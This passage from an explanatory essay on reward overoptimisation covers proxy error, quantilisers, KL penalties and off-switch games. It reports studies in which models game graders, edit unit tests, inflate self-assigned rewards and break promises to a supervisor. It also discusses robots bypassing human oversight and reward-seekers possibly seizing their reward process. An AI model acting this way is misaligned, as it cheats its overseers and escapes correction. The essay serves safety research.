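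Larger proxies and more training data gave better results, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Larger language models gained less from the optimisation but did not overoptimise more.

Suppose a proxy score is the true score plus independent noise, and the true score and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance. An answer whose proxy score is 4 points above average then has a true score 2 points above average, on average. The true gain is half the proxy gain, but answers with higher proxy scores are still better on average. Noise of this kind can't make the gold score fall, as it did in the experiment, so the proxies there must have had worse errors.

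*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extended these curves to training methods that skip the reward model and learn from people's preferences directly. It shows that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits these methods, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score, so overoptimisation still occurs without an explicit proxy.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the possible gain depends on the amount of data. For $M$ comparisons and a divergence of at most $K$, they found that it grows roughly as

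$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\ K\}}.$$

In tests with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion and up to 300,000 comparisons, the formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation. The paper also proves that, in a simplified model with normally distributed rewards, no way of using the data can beat a ceiling of this form.

The formula suggests optimising up to a divergence that grows with $\log M$, so ten times as much data justifies about 2.3 more units of divergence. Extra data bring diminishing returns, since going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the possible gain by only about 40%.

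In all these experiments a model supplied the "true" score, so they measure how far a proxy departs from the model that produced its labels. They do not measure any gap between those labels and what is good for people.

### Errors with heavy tails

A distribution has a heavy tail if extreme values are much more common than under a normal curve. Suppose the chance that the proxy overrates an answer by more than $x$ points is $1/x^2$, so it overrates one answer in a trillion by more than a million points. A policy that gives one of those answers 0.1% of the time and otherwise behaves like the initial model has a divergence from that model of at most 0.001 × ln(10¹²), or only about 0.03. But its average proxy score is about 1,000 points higher, and its other answers are no better. If scores followed a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1, the same divergence could raise the average by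 at most 0.24 points.

Limiting divergence therefore gives little protection against heavy-tailed error. Kwa and colleagues (2024) studied when this kind of failure is likely in RLHF.

Maier and colleagues summarise related results by El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Majka, who compare the tail of the error with the tail of the true goal. If the goal has the heavier tail, optimising the proxy remains useful. As the error's tail gets relatively heavier, further optimisation becomes useless and then harmful, and in some cases true utility falls without limit. Maier and colleagues think the harmful case is a plausible default for general-purpose AI, because a proxy for human preferences leaves many things unconstrained. However, the proofs cover only particular families of distributions, and nobody can measure the error's tail because nobody can write down the true goal. Designers can get partial evidence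 by asking people to judge the answers that score highest on the proxy, where a heavy tail would show up first.

### Distances between reward functions

Measures such as EPIC and STARC compare two reward functions directly, with the aim of bounding regret without training an agent. They first put both functions into a standard form. Without this step, subtracting one function from the other could show a large difference even when both lead to the same behaviour, for instance when one is double the other or they differ only by potential-based shaping.

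For utilities over a finite list of outcomes, the idea is simple. Subtract the average from each list of utilities, then divide the list by its length (the square root of the sum of its squares). Call the results $f$ for the truth and $g$ for the proxy, and let $\delta$ be the length of $f - g$. Let $p$ and $q$ be the outcome probabilities under the truly best act and the proxy's best act. The proxy doesn't prefer $p$, so $g \cdot (p - q) \le 0$, and therefore

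$$f \cdot (p - q) \le (f - g) \cdot (p - q) \le \sqrt{2}\,\delta,$$

because two lists of probabilities are never more than $\sqrt 2$ apart. Multiplying by the length of the centred true utilities turns this into a limit on regret in the original units.

Suppose the railway agent had valued the four states at 0.8, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.1. The distance $\delta$ would be 0.14, and regret would be at most 0.14. Choosing the second-best state would give a regret of 0.2, so the agent must send both trains straight on. The $2\varepsilon$ result limits regret only to 0.2, which doesn't quite exclude the second-best state. For the agent that likes crashes, $\delta$ is 1.5 and the limit on regret is 1.44, which is more than the whole range of values and so a clear warning about that agent's utility function.

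That calculation gives every state equal weight, which is impossible when there are too many states to list. EPIC, which Gleave and colleagues introduced in 2021 along with a bound on regret, samples transitions from a distribution the user chooses. After removing any shaping, it computes the correlation $\rho$ between the two reward functions and reports $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$, which runs from 0 for equivalent functions to 1 for opposite ones. The bound on regret is only as good as the sample's coverage. With equal weights, the reward function of the agent that likes crashes is at a distance of 0.75 from the true one. If the designer samples from ordinary operation and both trains turn in only one record in a thousand, the distance drops to 0.08, but a powerful agent still makes the trains crash.

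## Limiting the harm when the utility function is wrong

Changing what utility is defined over removes some errors but not all, and a designer's checks can miss others. The agent whose utility function favoured train crashes looked almost harmless when the designer checked samples of its ordinary operation. Designers therefore need ways to limit the damage from errors they haven't found. One approach keeps the agent unsure what its utility function should be, which gives it a reason to be careful or to ask. Another leaves the function unchanged but limits how hard the agent tries to maximise it.

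### Inverse reward design

*Inverse Reward Design* (2017) treats the reward function that designers wrote as evidence of what they want, not as a definition of it. The agent starts with a set of candidate true functions and a probability for each. It then estimates how well the written function would have served each candidate in the training environment. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) states the key assumption that designers tend to choose a function that leads to high true utility in that environment. The agent therefore raises the probability of candidates for which the written function would have been a good choice. In new situations, it avoids states whose value is very uncertain.

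Suppose the clinic's designers tested their agent only on adults. Once deployed, the agent can choose a fast schedule, which gains 10 units for adults but also changes how the clinic treats children, or a slow one, which gains 8 and leaves the children's treatment alone. The change for children might be worth −5, 0 or +5. Because testing involved no children, all three candidates explain the designers' choice equally well and stay equally probable. The fast schedule is then worth 5, 10 or 15. An agent that averages these values chooses the fast schedule, as it would have without any uncertainty, but an agent that compares the schedules by their worst-case values chooses the slow one. If the change was in fact worth +5, the cautious agent gains 7 units less than it could have.

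Uncertainty limits harm only if the agent is also cautious or, as Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) point out in *The Off-Switch Game*, can learn more about its reward function. According to *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021), inverse reward design reduced reward hacking in experiments, and after using it, a system can ask the user about the states it is least sure of.

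### Assistance games and the off switch

In an assistance game, also called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a person and a robot both try to maximise the person's utility. The robot doesn't know what that utility is and has to learn it from what the person does. Because the person is also a player, she can choose her actions partly to inform the robot.

The off-switch game is a very small assistance game. The robot has a plan and can carry it out at once, switch itself off, or announce the plan and wait. If it waits, the person either allows the plan or switches the robot off. Switching off is worth 0, whether the robot or the person does it. Suppose the plan is equally likely to be worth +10 or −10. Acting at once then has an expected utility of 0, the same as switching off. If the person knows which kind of plan it is, waiting has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 =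 5, because she allows the good plan and stops the bad one.

Now let $p$ be the robot's probability that the plan is good, and $e$ the chance that the person makes the wrong decision. Acting is worth $10(2p-1)$ and waiting is worth

$$10p(1-e) - 10(1-p)e = 10(p-e).$$

Waiting is therefore better than acting if and only if $e < 1 - p$, that is, when the person is less likely than the robot to be wrong.

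| Robot's probability that the plan is good | Act at once | Wait, person never errs | Wait, person errs 5% of the time | Wait, person errs 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 5.0 | 4.5 | 3.0 |
| 90% | 8.0 | 9.0 | 8.5 | 7.0 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 9.4 | 7.9 |
| 100% | 10.0 | 10.0 | 9.5 | 8.0 |

A robot that is 99% sure its action is good gains only 0.1 in expected utility by consulting a perfect judge, and it bypasses a judge who errs 5% of the time. Bypassing human judgment is sometimes right, as in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example of a self-driving car that shouldn't give an off switch to the toddler it is taking to preschool.

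They prove that with a fully rational person, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and that it is strictly better if the robot thinks the plan might be good and might be bad. If the robot's belief about the plan's utility is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the gain from waiting is

$$\sigma^2 s - |\mu|\,c,$$

where $s$ is the average rate at which the person's chance of allowing a plan rises with its utility, and $c$ is the chance that she overrules the robot's best guess. If her decisions have nothing to do with utility, $s$ is zero and the robot has no reason to wait. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the person is only boundedly rational, uncertainty is necessary for the robot to leave its switch alone.

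In calculations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had, so designers can't solve this by making it as unsure as possible. Extra uncertainty reduced its usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from. Their model also assumes that the robot can learn about the person's wishes only from her decision. A robot that could learn them in some other way might disable the switch, learn them, and then decide for itself.

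### When the true utility function is not among the candidates

The argument for waiting depends on what the robot believes. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) distinguishes the robot's belief about the plan's utility from the distribution that determines that utility. If the true utility function is not among the candidates the robot considers, learning can make the robot confident in a false one.

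Suppose patients mainly want to see the same doctor each time, but the clinic's agent considers only two possibilities, that they want short waits or that they want few visits. Each booking is twice as likely under "short waits" as under "few visits", so after ten bookings the odds are 1,024 to 1 in favour of "short waits". If a plan to reassign patients to any free doctor is worth +10 under "short waits" and −10 under "few visits", the agent thinks there is about a 0.1% chance that the plan is bad. Before the bookings it would have asked a receptionist who errs 1% of the time, but now it goes ahead without asking. More data of the same kind will make it more confident.

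One reply is to reserve some probability for "something not on the list". If the agent always keeps 5% there, and thinks the plan is equally likely to be good or bad in that case, the chance of a bad plan never falls below 2.5%, so it keeps asking the receptionist. This works only if evidence can't lower the 5%, but then the agent keeps asking even after it has learned everything it needs. Another reply is to have the agent stop whenever people do things that are improbable under all its candidates. That would catch some omissions, but not the one in the example if the bookings look ordinary under "short waits". Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left the effects of a wrong model to later work, and suggested looking for robot policies that work across a whole class of human behaviour.

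A complete list of candidates wouldn't be enough either. Cross and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Armstrong and Mindermann that nobody can deduce an irrational agent's preferences from its behaviour alone. For example, a patient who misses an appointment may not want treatment, or may want it but be forgetful. The agent has to make an assumption about when people act on their preferences, and a wrong assumption can also make it confident that people want something they don't.

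### Quantilisers

The theorems on proxy failure mostly concern agents that optimise without limit, and Marklund and colleagues found that an agent of limited capability can be both safe and useful. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a precise way to limit optimisation, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. The designer supplies a trusted probability distribution over acts, such as how often a competent person might do each one. The agent, called a quantiliser, ranks these acts by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction $q$, in proportion to their trusted probabilities. At $q$ = 1 it imitates the trusted distribution, and as $q$ approaches 0 it becomes a maximiser over the acts in that distribution.

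Let $D(a)$ be the trusted probability of act $a$, and let $c(a)$ be the harm it does that the utility function misses, which is never negative. Restricting the choice to the top fraction $q$ multiplies an act's probability by at most $1/q$, so the quantiliser's probability $Q(a)$ is at most $D(a)/q$. Therefore

$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a D(a)\,c(a).$$

Suppose one act in 10,000 does 100 units of harm and the rest do none. The trusted distribution's expected harm is 0.01, so a quantiliser with $q$ = 0.01 has an expected harm of at most 1. A maximiser does 100 units of harm if its utility function ranks the harmful act first.

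The designer can use the bound to choose $q$. If the trusted acts have scores spread evenly from 0 to 10, the top fraction $q$ averages $10 - 5q$. Subtracting the largest possible expected harm, $0.01/q$, leaves 4.99 for pure imitation ($q = 1$) and 8.95 at $q = 0.01$. The best choice is about $q = 0.045$, which leaves 9.55. This calculation requires an estimate of the expected harm from the trusted distribution, which is hard to get for rare disasters.

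Taylor showed that no other strategy with the same guarantee against every possible pattern of harm achieves a higher expected utility than a quantiliser. An agent that accepts any result above a threshold might meet that threshold by building a maximiser, which a quantiliser will rarely do if the act is very unusual under the trusted distribution.

The bound covers only one decision. Suppose a disaster takes three steps, each with a probability of 1% under the trusted distribution, so that ordinary behaviour completes all three one time in a million. A quantiliser that applies $q$ = 0.01 at every step may take each step with certainty and so always cause the disaster. If it ranks whole plans instead, the chance of disaster is at most one in 10,000, but whole plans are much harder to rank. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* gives an efficient algorithm for sequences of decisions, on the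 assumption that the costs are independent. That assumption fails when a disaster occurs only if the steps combine, as in this example.

Quantilisers also do badly when ordinary acts have large effects in both directions. If half the trusted acts have hidden side effects worth +1,000 and the other half −1,000, the side effects average 0 under imitation. A quantiliser with $q$ = 0.5 might choose only from the bad half, for an average of −1,000. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) proves that quantilising gives the best guarantee if there is a limit to how good the unmodelled effects can be. With no limit in either direction, only exact imitation has any guarantee.

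Carey also compared the methods in three simulated tasks with faulty rewards. In one, a pinball agent could score by trapping the ball between two bumpers. The reinforcement learners exploited the faults and scored lower on the true reward than the quantilisers in all three tasks. But the quantilisers clearly beat plain imitation only in a hopping task, at $q$ = 0.01, and did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two.

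### Penalties for leaving a reference model

Developers of language models more often start from a reference model $\pi_0$ and penalise the new model $\pi$ for moving away from it. They maximise

$$E_\pi[U] - \beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0),$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy is

$$\pi^*(a) = \frac{\pi_0(a)\,e^{U(a)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_b \pi_0(b)\,e^{U(b)/\beta},$$

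because the objective equals $\beta \ln Z - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$, and the divergence is smallest when $\pi = \pi^*$. This is the Boltzmann optimiser from the railway example, with optimising power $1/\beta$.

Unlike a quantiliser, this policy has no fixed limit on how much more likely an act can become. Suppose the reference model again takes the harmful act one time in 10,000, every other act scores 0, and $\beta$ is 2.

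| Score that the faulty function gives the harmful act | Expected harm with the penalty | Expected harm with a quantiliser, $q$ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 20 | 69 | 1 |
| 40 | 100 | 1 |

The penalty works only if the faulty function doesn't overrate bad acts too much. Heavy-tailed errors can make it fail because, as in the earlier example, giving extremely overrated answers very occasionally adds almost no divergence. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that when the reference model's scores have a heavy tail, the average score has no upper limit, however small the allowed divergence. The sum $Z$ is then infinite, so no best policy exists. If scores become exponentially rarer as they rise, the same strategy adds roughly one unit of divergence for each point it adds to the average, however extreme the answers are.

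Kwa and colleagues also prove that relaxing the penalty raises true utility without limit if the error and true utility are independent, both have light tails, and true utility has no upper limit. In two open reward models, they found scores consistent with light tails. They also searched for text that one of the models would wrongly score highly. If 1% of outputs had been the best such text they found, divergence would have risen by 13.35 units and the score by less than 0.03 points.

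Even if the reward model's errors are light-tailed, strong optimisation can fail to raise true utility when those errors depend on the quality of the answer. Suppose true utility is normally distributed, and the reward model judges very good and very bad answers perfectly but makes large random errors on mediocre ones. The highest scores then go mostly to mediocre answers, and strong optimisation brings true utility back to average. Kwa and colleagues suspect that some dependence between errors and quality explains why the gold score fell in the experiments by Gao and colleagues. Designers can remove a heavy tail by capping the reward, but a stock-trading agent with a capped reward has no reason to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

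### Early stopping

Early stopping means ending training before optimising the proxy does the most damage. Developers save copies of the model as it trains, test each copy with a measure they trust more than the proxy, and keep the one that scores best. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) adds a diagnostic for detecting reward hacking during training, which can trigger the stop.

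The method protects only against harm that the second measure detects. A test of 1,000 answers has less than a 10% chance of including an act that occurs once in 10,000 answers. Averages can also hide harm. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues trained a small model on mathematics problems without a penalty. Between steps 250 and 1,000, its accuracy rose from 87.0% to 87.9% on the easiest fifth of questions and fell from 15.2% to 14.3% on the hardest fifth. The best time to stop training therefore depended on which questions mattered most.

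### What each method costs and assumes

| Method | Cost in performance | What designers must already trust |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse reward design | Passes up unfamiliar options that are good | The candidate functions, and the proxy's results in training |
| Assistance game | Delays, questions and people's mistakes | The candidate functions, and a model of how behaviour reveals wishes |
| Quantiliser | Rarely finds acts that are very rare in the trusted distribution | That the trusted distribution does little harm on average |
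| Penalty for leaving a reference model | Holds back good changes as well as bad ones | The reference model, and the pattern of errors in the proxy |
| Early stopping | Gives up later improvements | A second measure that is better than the proxy |

Suppose the clinic's best schedule is one that a person would try once in a billion decisions. An agent in an assistance game can propose it and get approval, but a quantiliser with $q$ = 0.01 will choose it at most once in ten million decisions. However, the quantiliser's guarantee needs no theory of what people want or how they make mistakes, which is the part of an assistance game most likely to fail. The quantiliser's assumptions are easier to check where people already do a job safely and the agent only has to do it somewhat better than where no one has done the job before and there is no trusted distribution.

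Quantilisers also lack a standard training method, which a reply in Forethought's newsletter calls an open problem. For single answers, best-of-$n$ sampling is a practical substitute. A given answer is at most $n$ times as likely to appear among $n$ samples as in one, so expected harm is at most $n$ times the original model's.

Designers can also make errors in the utility function easier to correct. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) gives conditions under which it is best to train a model to predict accurately and apply preferences afterwards. For example, if missing an illness is nine times as bad as treating a healthy patient, a clinic should treat anyone whose chance of illness is above 10%. If the designers later decide the ratio is four to one, they only have to raise the threshold to 20%. By contrast, a model trained on the original ratio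 may no longer distinguish between patients whose chances of illness fall between those thresholds. Gans adds that building preferences into the model can still be better when its users would apply the threshold badly.

### Tests on language models

Ackermann and colleagues also compared ways of limiting optimisation. Their alternative to the KL penalty, gradient regularisation, steers training away from sharp peaks, where a small change in the model would greatly change its score. They argue that such peaks often come from faults in the proxy. They trained Qwen2.5 models on school mathematics problems, using either a fixed rule or another language model to judge the answers. The table shows the models' accuracy on test questions.

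| Training | 0.5B model, rule | 1.5B model, rule | 0.5B model, judge | 1.5B model, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No restriction | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularisation | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

When a language model was the judge, the larger model trained without a restriction ended up far worse than before training. Ackermann and colleagues saw models fool the judge with extra brackets and invented formatting tags. The fixed rule is harder to fool. With it, the penalty lowered the smaller model's score by 8 points, and several recent training recipes omit the penalty for rewards of this kind. Gradient regularisation did best in every column, but Ackermann and colleagues warn that it could make things worse if a proxy is wrong over a broad, flat region.

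In a separate test on general instructions, every run was stopped early. Early stopping alone raised a 3B model's win rate against reference answers from 26.3% to 44.2%. The win rate was 52.8% with an added KL penalty and 59.2% with gradient regularisation. Early stopping alone did not improve a 0.5B model.

Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, found that the model's parameters changed direction much more in runs with reward hacking than in clean runs. They therefore confined updates to directions taken from a clean reference, which delayed the use of shortcuts in mathematics tasks. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) is closer to inverse reward design, because it subtracts a penalty for uncertainty from each answer's score before best-of-$n$ sampling selects the highest-scoring answer.

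A penalty may also have smaller drawbacks if it applies only in some contexts. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on coding problems with a grader that accepted any solution if the model supplied its own test function that ran without an error. One version had an ordinary KL penalty. Another was trained under a "programmer" prompt, but the penalty applied only to changes in how the model responded without any special prompt. A third used inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt encourages hacking so that the habit is less likely to carry over to other prompts. The table shows results under the programmer prompt.

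| Training | Correct solutions | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.0% | 0.0% |
| No restriction | 45.4% | 49.8% |
| Ordinary KL penalty | 40.7% | 0.0% |
| Penalty under the default prompt only | 44.2% | 0.2% |
| Inoculation prompting | 39.1% | 42.7% |

The unrestricted model used a self-written test to pass wrong code 53.6% of the time, even under a prompt that forbade hacking. Both penalties almost eliminated this exploit, and the narrower one seems to have kept most of the gain in accuracy. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the narrower penalty makes the model less likely to try the exploit in any context, so training has fewer chances to reward it. Accuracy varied by several points between runs, so the narrower penalty's advantage over the ordinary one is less certain than the drop in hacking. The hacking rate counts only this exploit, so it would miss any others the model had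 learned.

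## Checking what a trained model pursues

A model that no longer uses a known exploit may care about writing correct code, or it may have learned that this exploit now lowers its reward. These two possibilities lead to the same behaviour in training but different behaviour once the scoring changes. In the formal models, a designer writes a utility function and the agent maximises it. In practice, the designer writes a reward function, and an algorithm uses the rewards to adjust the model's parameters. The model's goals, if it has any, result from that process, so a reviewer can't determine them from the reward function and has to test for them.

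### What reward does during training

REINFORCE, one of the simplest algorithms for training a policy, updates the model after each action by

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,(r - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability the model gives to action $a$ in situation $s$, $r$ is the reward, $b$ is a baseline such as the recent average reward, and $\alpha$ sets the step size. Suppose the clinic's agent is equally likely to book the sickest patient or the easiest one, and a single parameter sets the log-odds of booking the sickest. It books the sickest, and the reward is 1 above the baseline. With $\alpha$ = 1, the parameter rises by 0.5, which raises the probability of booking the sickest next time from 50% to 62%. The reward only scales the update, so the agent doesn't need to see it or know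 that it exists.

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that reward shapes a model's behaviour without becoming its goal. Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward. Suppose someone trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The robot is processing rubbish and bins when the reward arrives, so the reward strengthens its routines for recognising rubbish, picking it up and carrying it. Later the robot works out that the button causes the reward. It has no reason to press the button, because training has never strengthened any thought about reward. It can also foresee that pressing the button would train it to press more and collect less rubbish, which is bad by its current standards.

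Turner argues that selecting for high reward in training need not produce agents that pursue reward, just as evolution selected for genetic fitness, yet people mostly pursue other things. If a robot gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, selecting for reward selects equally strongly for reaching goals and for reaching red objects. Some theorems guarantee that certain algorithms find the reward-maximising policy, but they assume the agent explores far more than any real agent could survive. Turner accepts that AIXI maximises reward by definition, but denies that trained systems approximate AIXI.

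This shows that a model trained on reward need not pursue reward. It gives less reason to predict that models won't, because if selection can't distinguish between the goal and the red object, it can't weed out reward optimisers either. Turner's prediction depends on the agent learning to care about rubbish before it has any concept of reward. Language models have already read about rewards, graders and tests when reinforcement learning starts, so training can strengthen their existing thoughts about graders. Turner acknowledged in the essay that he had not analysed this case, and he has since said that it makes reward optimisation more likely.

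### Why varied training might favour seeking reward

Reward-seeking, or thinking about what the grader wants, helps on every task, whereas most habits help on only one kind of task. Suppose each training step doubles the strength of every strategy that would earn reward on that step's task, and that reward-seeking starts out a thousandth as strong as each habit. After 12 steps split evenly between two kinds of task, each habit has doubled 6 times and reward-seeking 12 times, so reward-seeking is only 6% as strong as a habit. If the 12 steps cover ten kinds of task, each habit has doubled only 1.2 times on average, and reward-seeking ends up 1.8 times as strong as a habit.

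*Physics of RL* uses a mathematical toy model to argue for the same hypothesis, that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. In that model, reward-seeking comes to dominate if training is diverse enough, even when it starts out very rare. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), which has co-authors at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Such work could explain why reward-seeking spreads, but reviewers still need a way to check whether a particular model seeks reward.

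Reward-seeking and reward hacking can occur separately. A model that has learned to skip any difficult test is reward hacking, even if it has no concept of a grader. If a reward-seeking model predicts that its grader will reward honest work, it may never hack.

A model might also seek reward, either for its own sake or as a means to something else. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call the first kind terminal and the second instrumental. Suppose training has left the clinic's agent wanting short waiting times above everything else, and it expects the clinic to retrain it if its score drops. This agent is an instrumental reward-seeker, and it will do whatever the scorer rewards for as long as the scorer can affect its future. A terminal reward-seeker looks the same while someone is grading. Once graders lose their influence,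 the instrumental one has no reason to keep pleasing them, whereas the terminal one might try to take over the process that produces the reward.

### Teaching two copies of a model opposite beliefs

One test is to tell a model in its prompt what the grader rewards and see whether it obeys. This is unreliable because models can recognise it as a test, as Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI found. One model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that. Reading a model's written reasoning is also unreliable, since a model can act on a belief about its grader without mentioning it.

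They therefore changed the model's beliefs by training it on synthetic documents. For each claim they wanted the model to believe, another language model wrote about 4,600 news articles, memos, papers and other texts that treated the claim as fact. The documents describe what somebody rewards or prefers but never show an AI acting on it, so the model has no examples of the behaviour to imitate.

Giving a model one new belief about what the grader rewards is not enough to show whether it is trying to please the grader. If the documents say that the grader prefers list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in the programming language Python, to ordinary loops, and the model then writes more comprehensions, it may be trying to please the grader, or it may have inferred that users want them too. In early trials, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned from the documents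 that EU law favoured comprehensions, concluded that the leadership must endorse EU law, and started writing comprehensions.

The final method sets two parties against each other. One copy of the model learns that the grader wants comprehensions and users want loops, and another copy learns the reverse. Write $R$ for the share of answers with feature $f$ (here, comprehensions), $G$ for the grader and $D$ for the other party. The measure is

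$$R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f).$$

A model that always obeys the grader scores 1, and one that always obeys users scores −1. A model that writes comprehensions 80% of the time, regardless of what the grader or users want, scores 0.

Højmark and colleagues often report the gap in log-odds, because a percentage near 0 or 100 can move only a little closer to that limit. A rise from 50% to 59% multiplies the odds by 1.4, while a rise from 90% to 99% multiplies them by 11.

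To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the measure identified the right party for all three. On three other sets of coding tasks, it showed the version trained to please users leaning slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to that version's training and point out that the original model already favoured the grader. They may be right, but a measure biased towards the grader would give the same result. Such a bias would matter less in their next test, which compared two stages of one model using the same documents.

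### Results for o3 and for models trained to cheat

Højmark and colleagues tested four checkpoints (copies saved at different stages) from a training run of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. They trained 36 versions of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three coding-style features, six pairs of parties and two directions of disagreement. The parties were the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, a fictional EU law.

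Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the gap in the grader's favour over each of the three other parties grew between the early and late checkpoints. The gaps between those other parties changed comparatively little. If the later checkpoints had simply absorbed the documents better, those gaps should have grown too. The increase in the grader's favour was clear on short Python tasks but smaller or uncertain on some others.

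A preference for one kind of quotation mark is harmless, so they also tested honesty. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain file-editing tool, but it can't finish the job without that tool. Some copies learned that the grader rewards completing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and others learned the reverse. The table shows how often the copies broke the promise. Each figure comes from about 300 runs.

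| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards task completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint already broke the promise at close to the 87% rate before it learned anything from the documents, so believing that the grader rewards task completion didn't make an honest model dishonest. But the model became much more honest when it believed that the grader rewards honesty, even though it had also learned that the leadership wanted the task done at any cost. Both of the early checkpoint's rates were well below its starting rate, perhaps because all the documents drew attention to promises.

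In one transcript, which the researchers say they hand-picked, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure. It then reasoned that keeping its word would make the grader's unit tests fail, so it made the promise and broke it. In a second task, the model faces negative consequences unless it falsifies regulatory reports. The gap there was also small for the early checkpoint and large for the late one.

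Højmark and colleagues then tested two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on coding problems. The training rewarded any solution that passed the unit tests, and the models learned to edit the tests. When the choice was between comprehensions and loops, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the cheating version. In Kimi K2.5 it rose only from 2 to 15, which fits Redwood's impression that this model had learned less from the training. The documents never mention editing tests, so the models seem to have learned something broader than how to edit them.

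### How far these results reach

The evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from one run of one family of models. That run left out safety training, so it doesn't establish how the o3 that OpenAI released would behave. Most of the tasks were short and simple. The comparison also covers only the parties in the documents, so something else, such as OpenAI's published rules for its models, might influence the model more than the grader does.

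Negative results are hard to interpret. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training many times before the method worked reliably, and models sometimes failed to recall new beliefs during a task that they could state when asked directly. Training on the documents might also change a model in unintended ways. More capable models might notice that someone has planted a belief and hide how they would otherwise have acted.

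vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to replicate the study on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Either Olmo's training did not make it seek reward, or the method did not work on Olmo. For now, nobody should assume that every model trained this way becomes a reward-seeker.

### Models that grade themselves

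In those experiments somebody else supplied the reward. Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, let models set it themselves. They trained two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to classify film reviews, do single-digit arithmetic and summarise news articles in a sentence. There were three conditions:

- The model answered, and an external check set the reward.
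- The model answered and graded itself, but the external check still set the reward.
- The model answered and graded itself, and its own grade was the reward.

The second and third conditions use the same prompts, so any difference between them comes from the link between grade and reward. The third condition works like a delusion box that is certain to exist, so giving full marks always earns more reward than giving an honest grade below the maximum.

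On summaries, Llama's reward rose to about 0.95 when its own grades determined its reward, while its measured accuracy stayed at about 0.05. With an external check, reward and accuracy were both about 0.20. Self-assigned grades exceeded accuracy by as much as 0.92 on summaries and by about 0.20 on film reviews. Mistral inflated its grades but still got 75% of the arithmetic right, so a model can learn to cheat without abandoning the task.

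When the self-grade didn't affect the reward, self-grades for summaries still exceeded accuracy by about 0.55. Africa and Ting interpret this as overconfidence, but some of the gap may come from how accuracy was measured. The measure compares each summary's wording with a reference summary, so it gives a low score to a good summary that uses different words.

The experiment shows that training strengthens reward tampering when tampering raises reward, but it does not establish that the models pursued reward. REINFORCE, which Africa and Ting used, would strengthen the habit of writing a high grade even in a model with no concept of reward, as Turner's argument suggests. One test would be to teach the trained model that high grades now lower its reward, then see whether it stops giving them, as a reward-seeker would, or continues out of habit.

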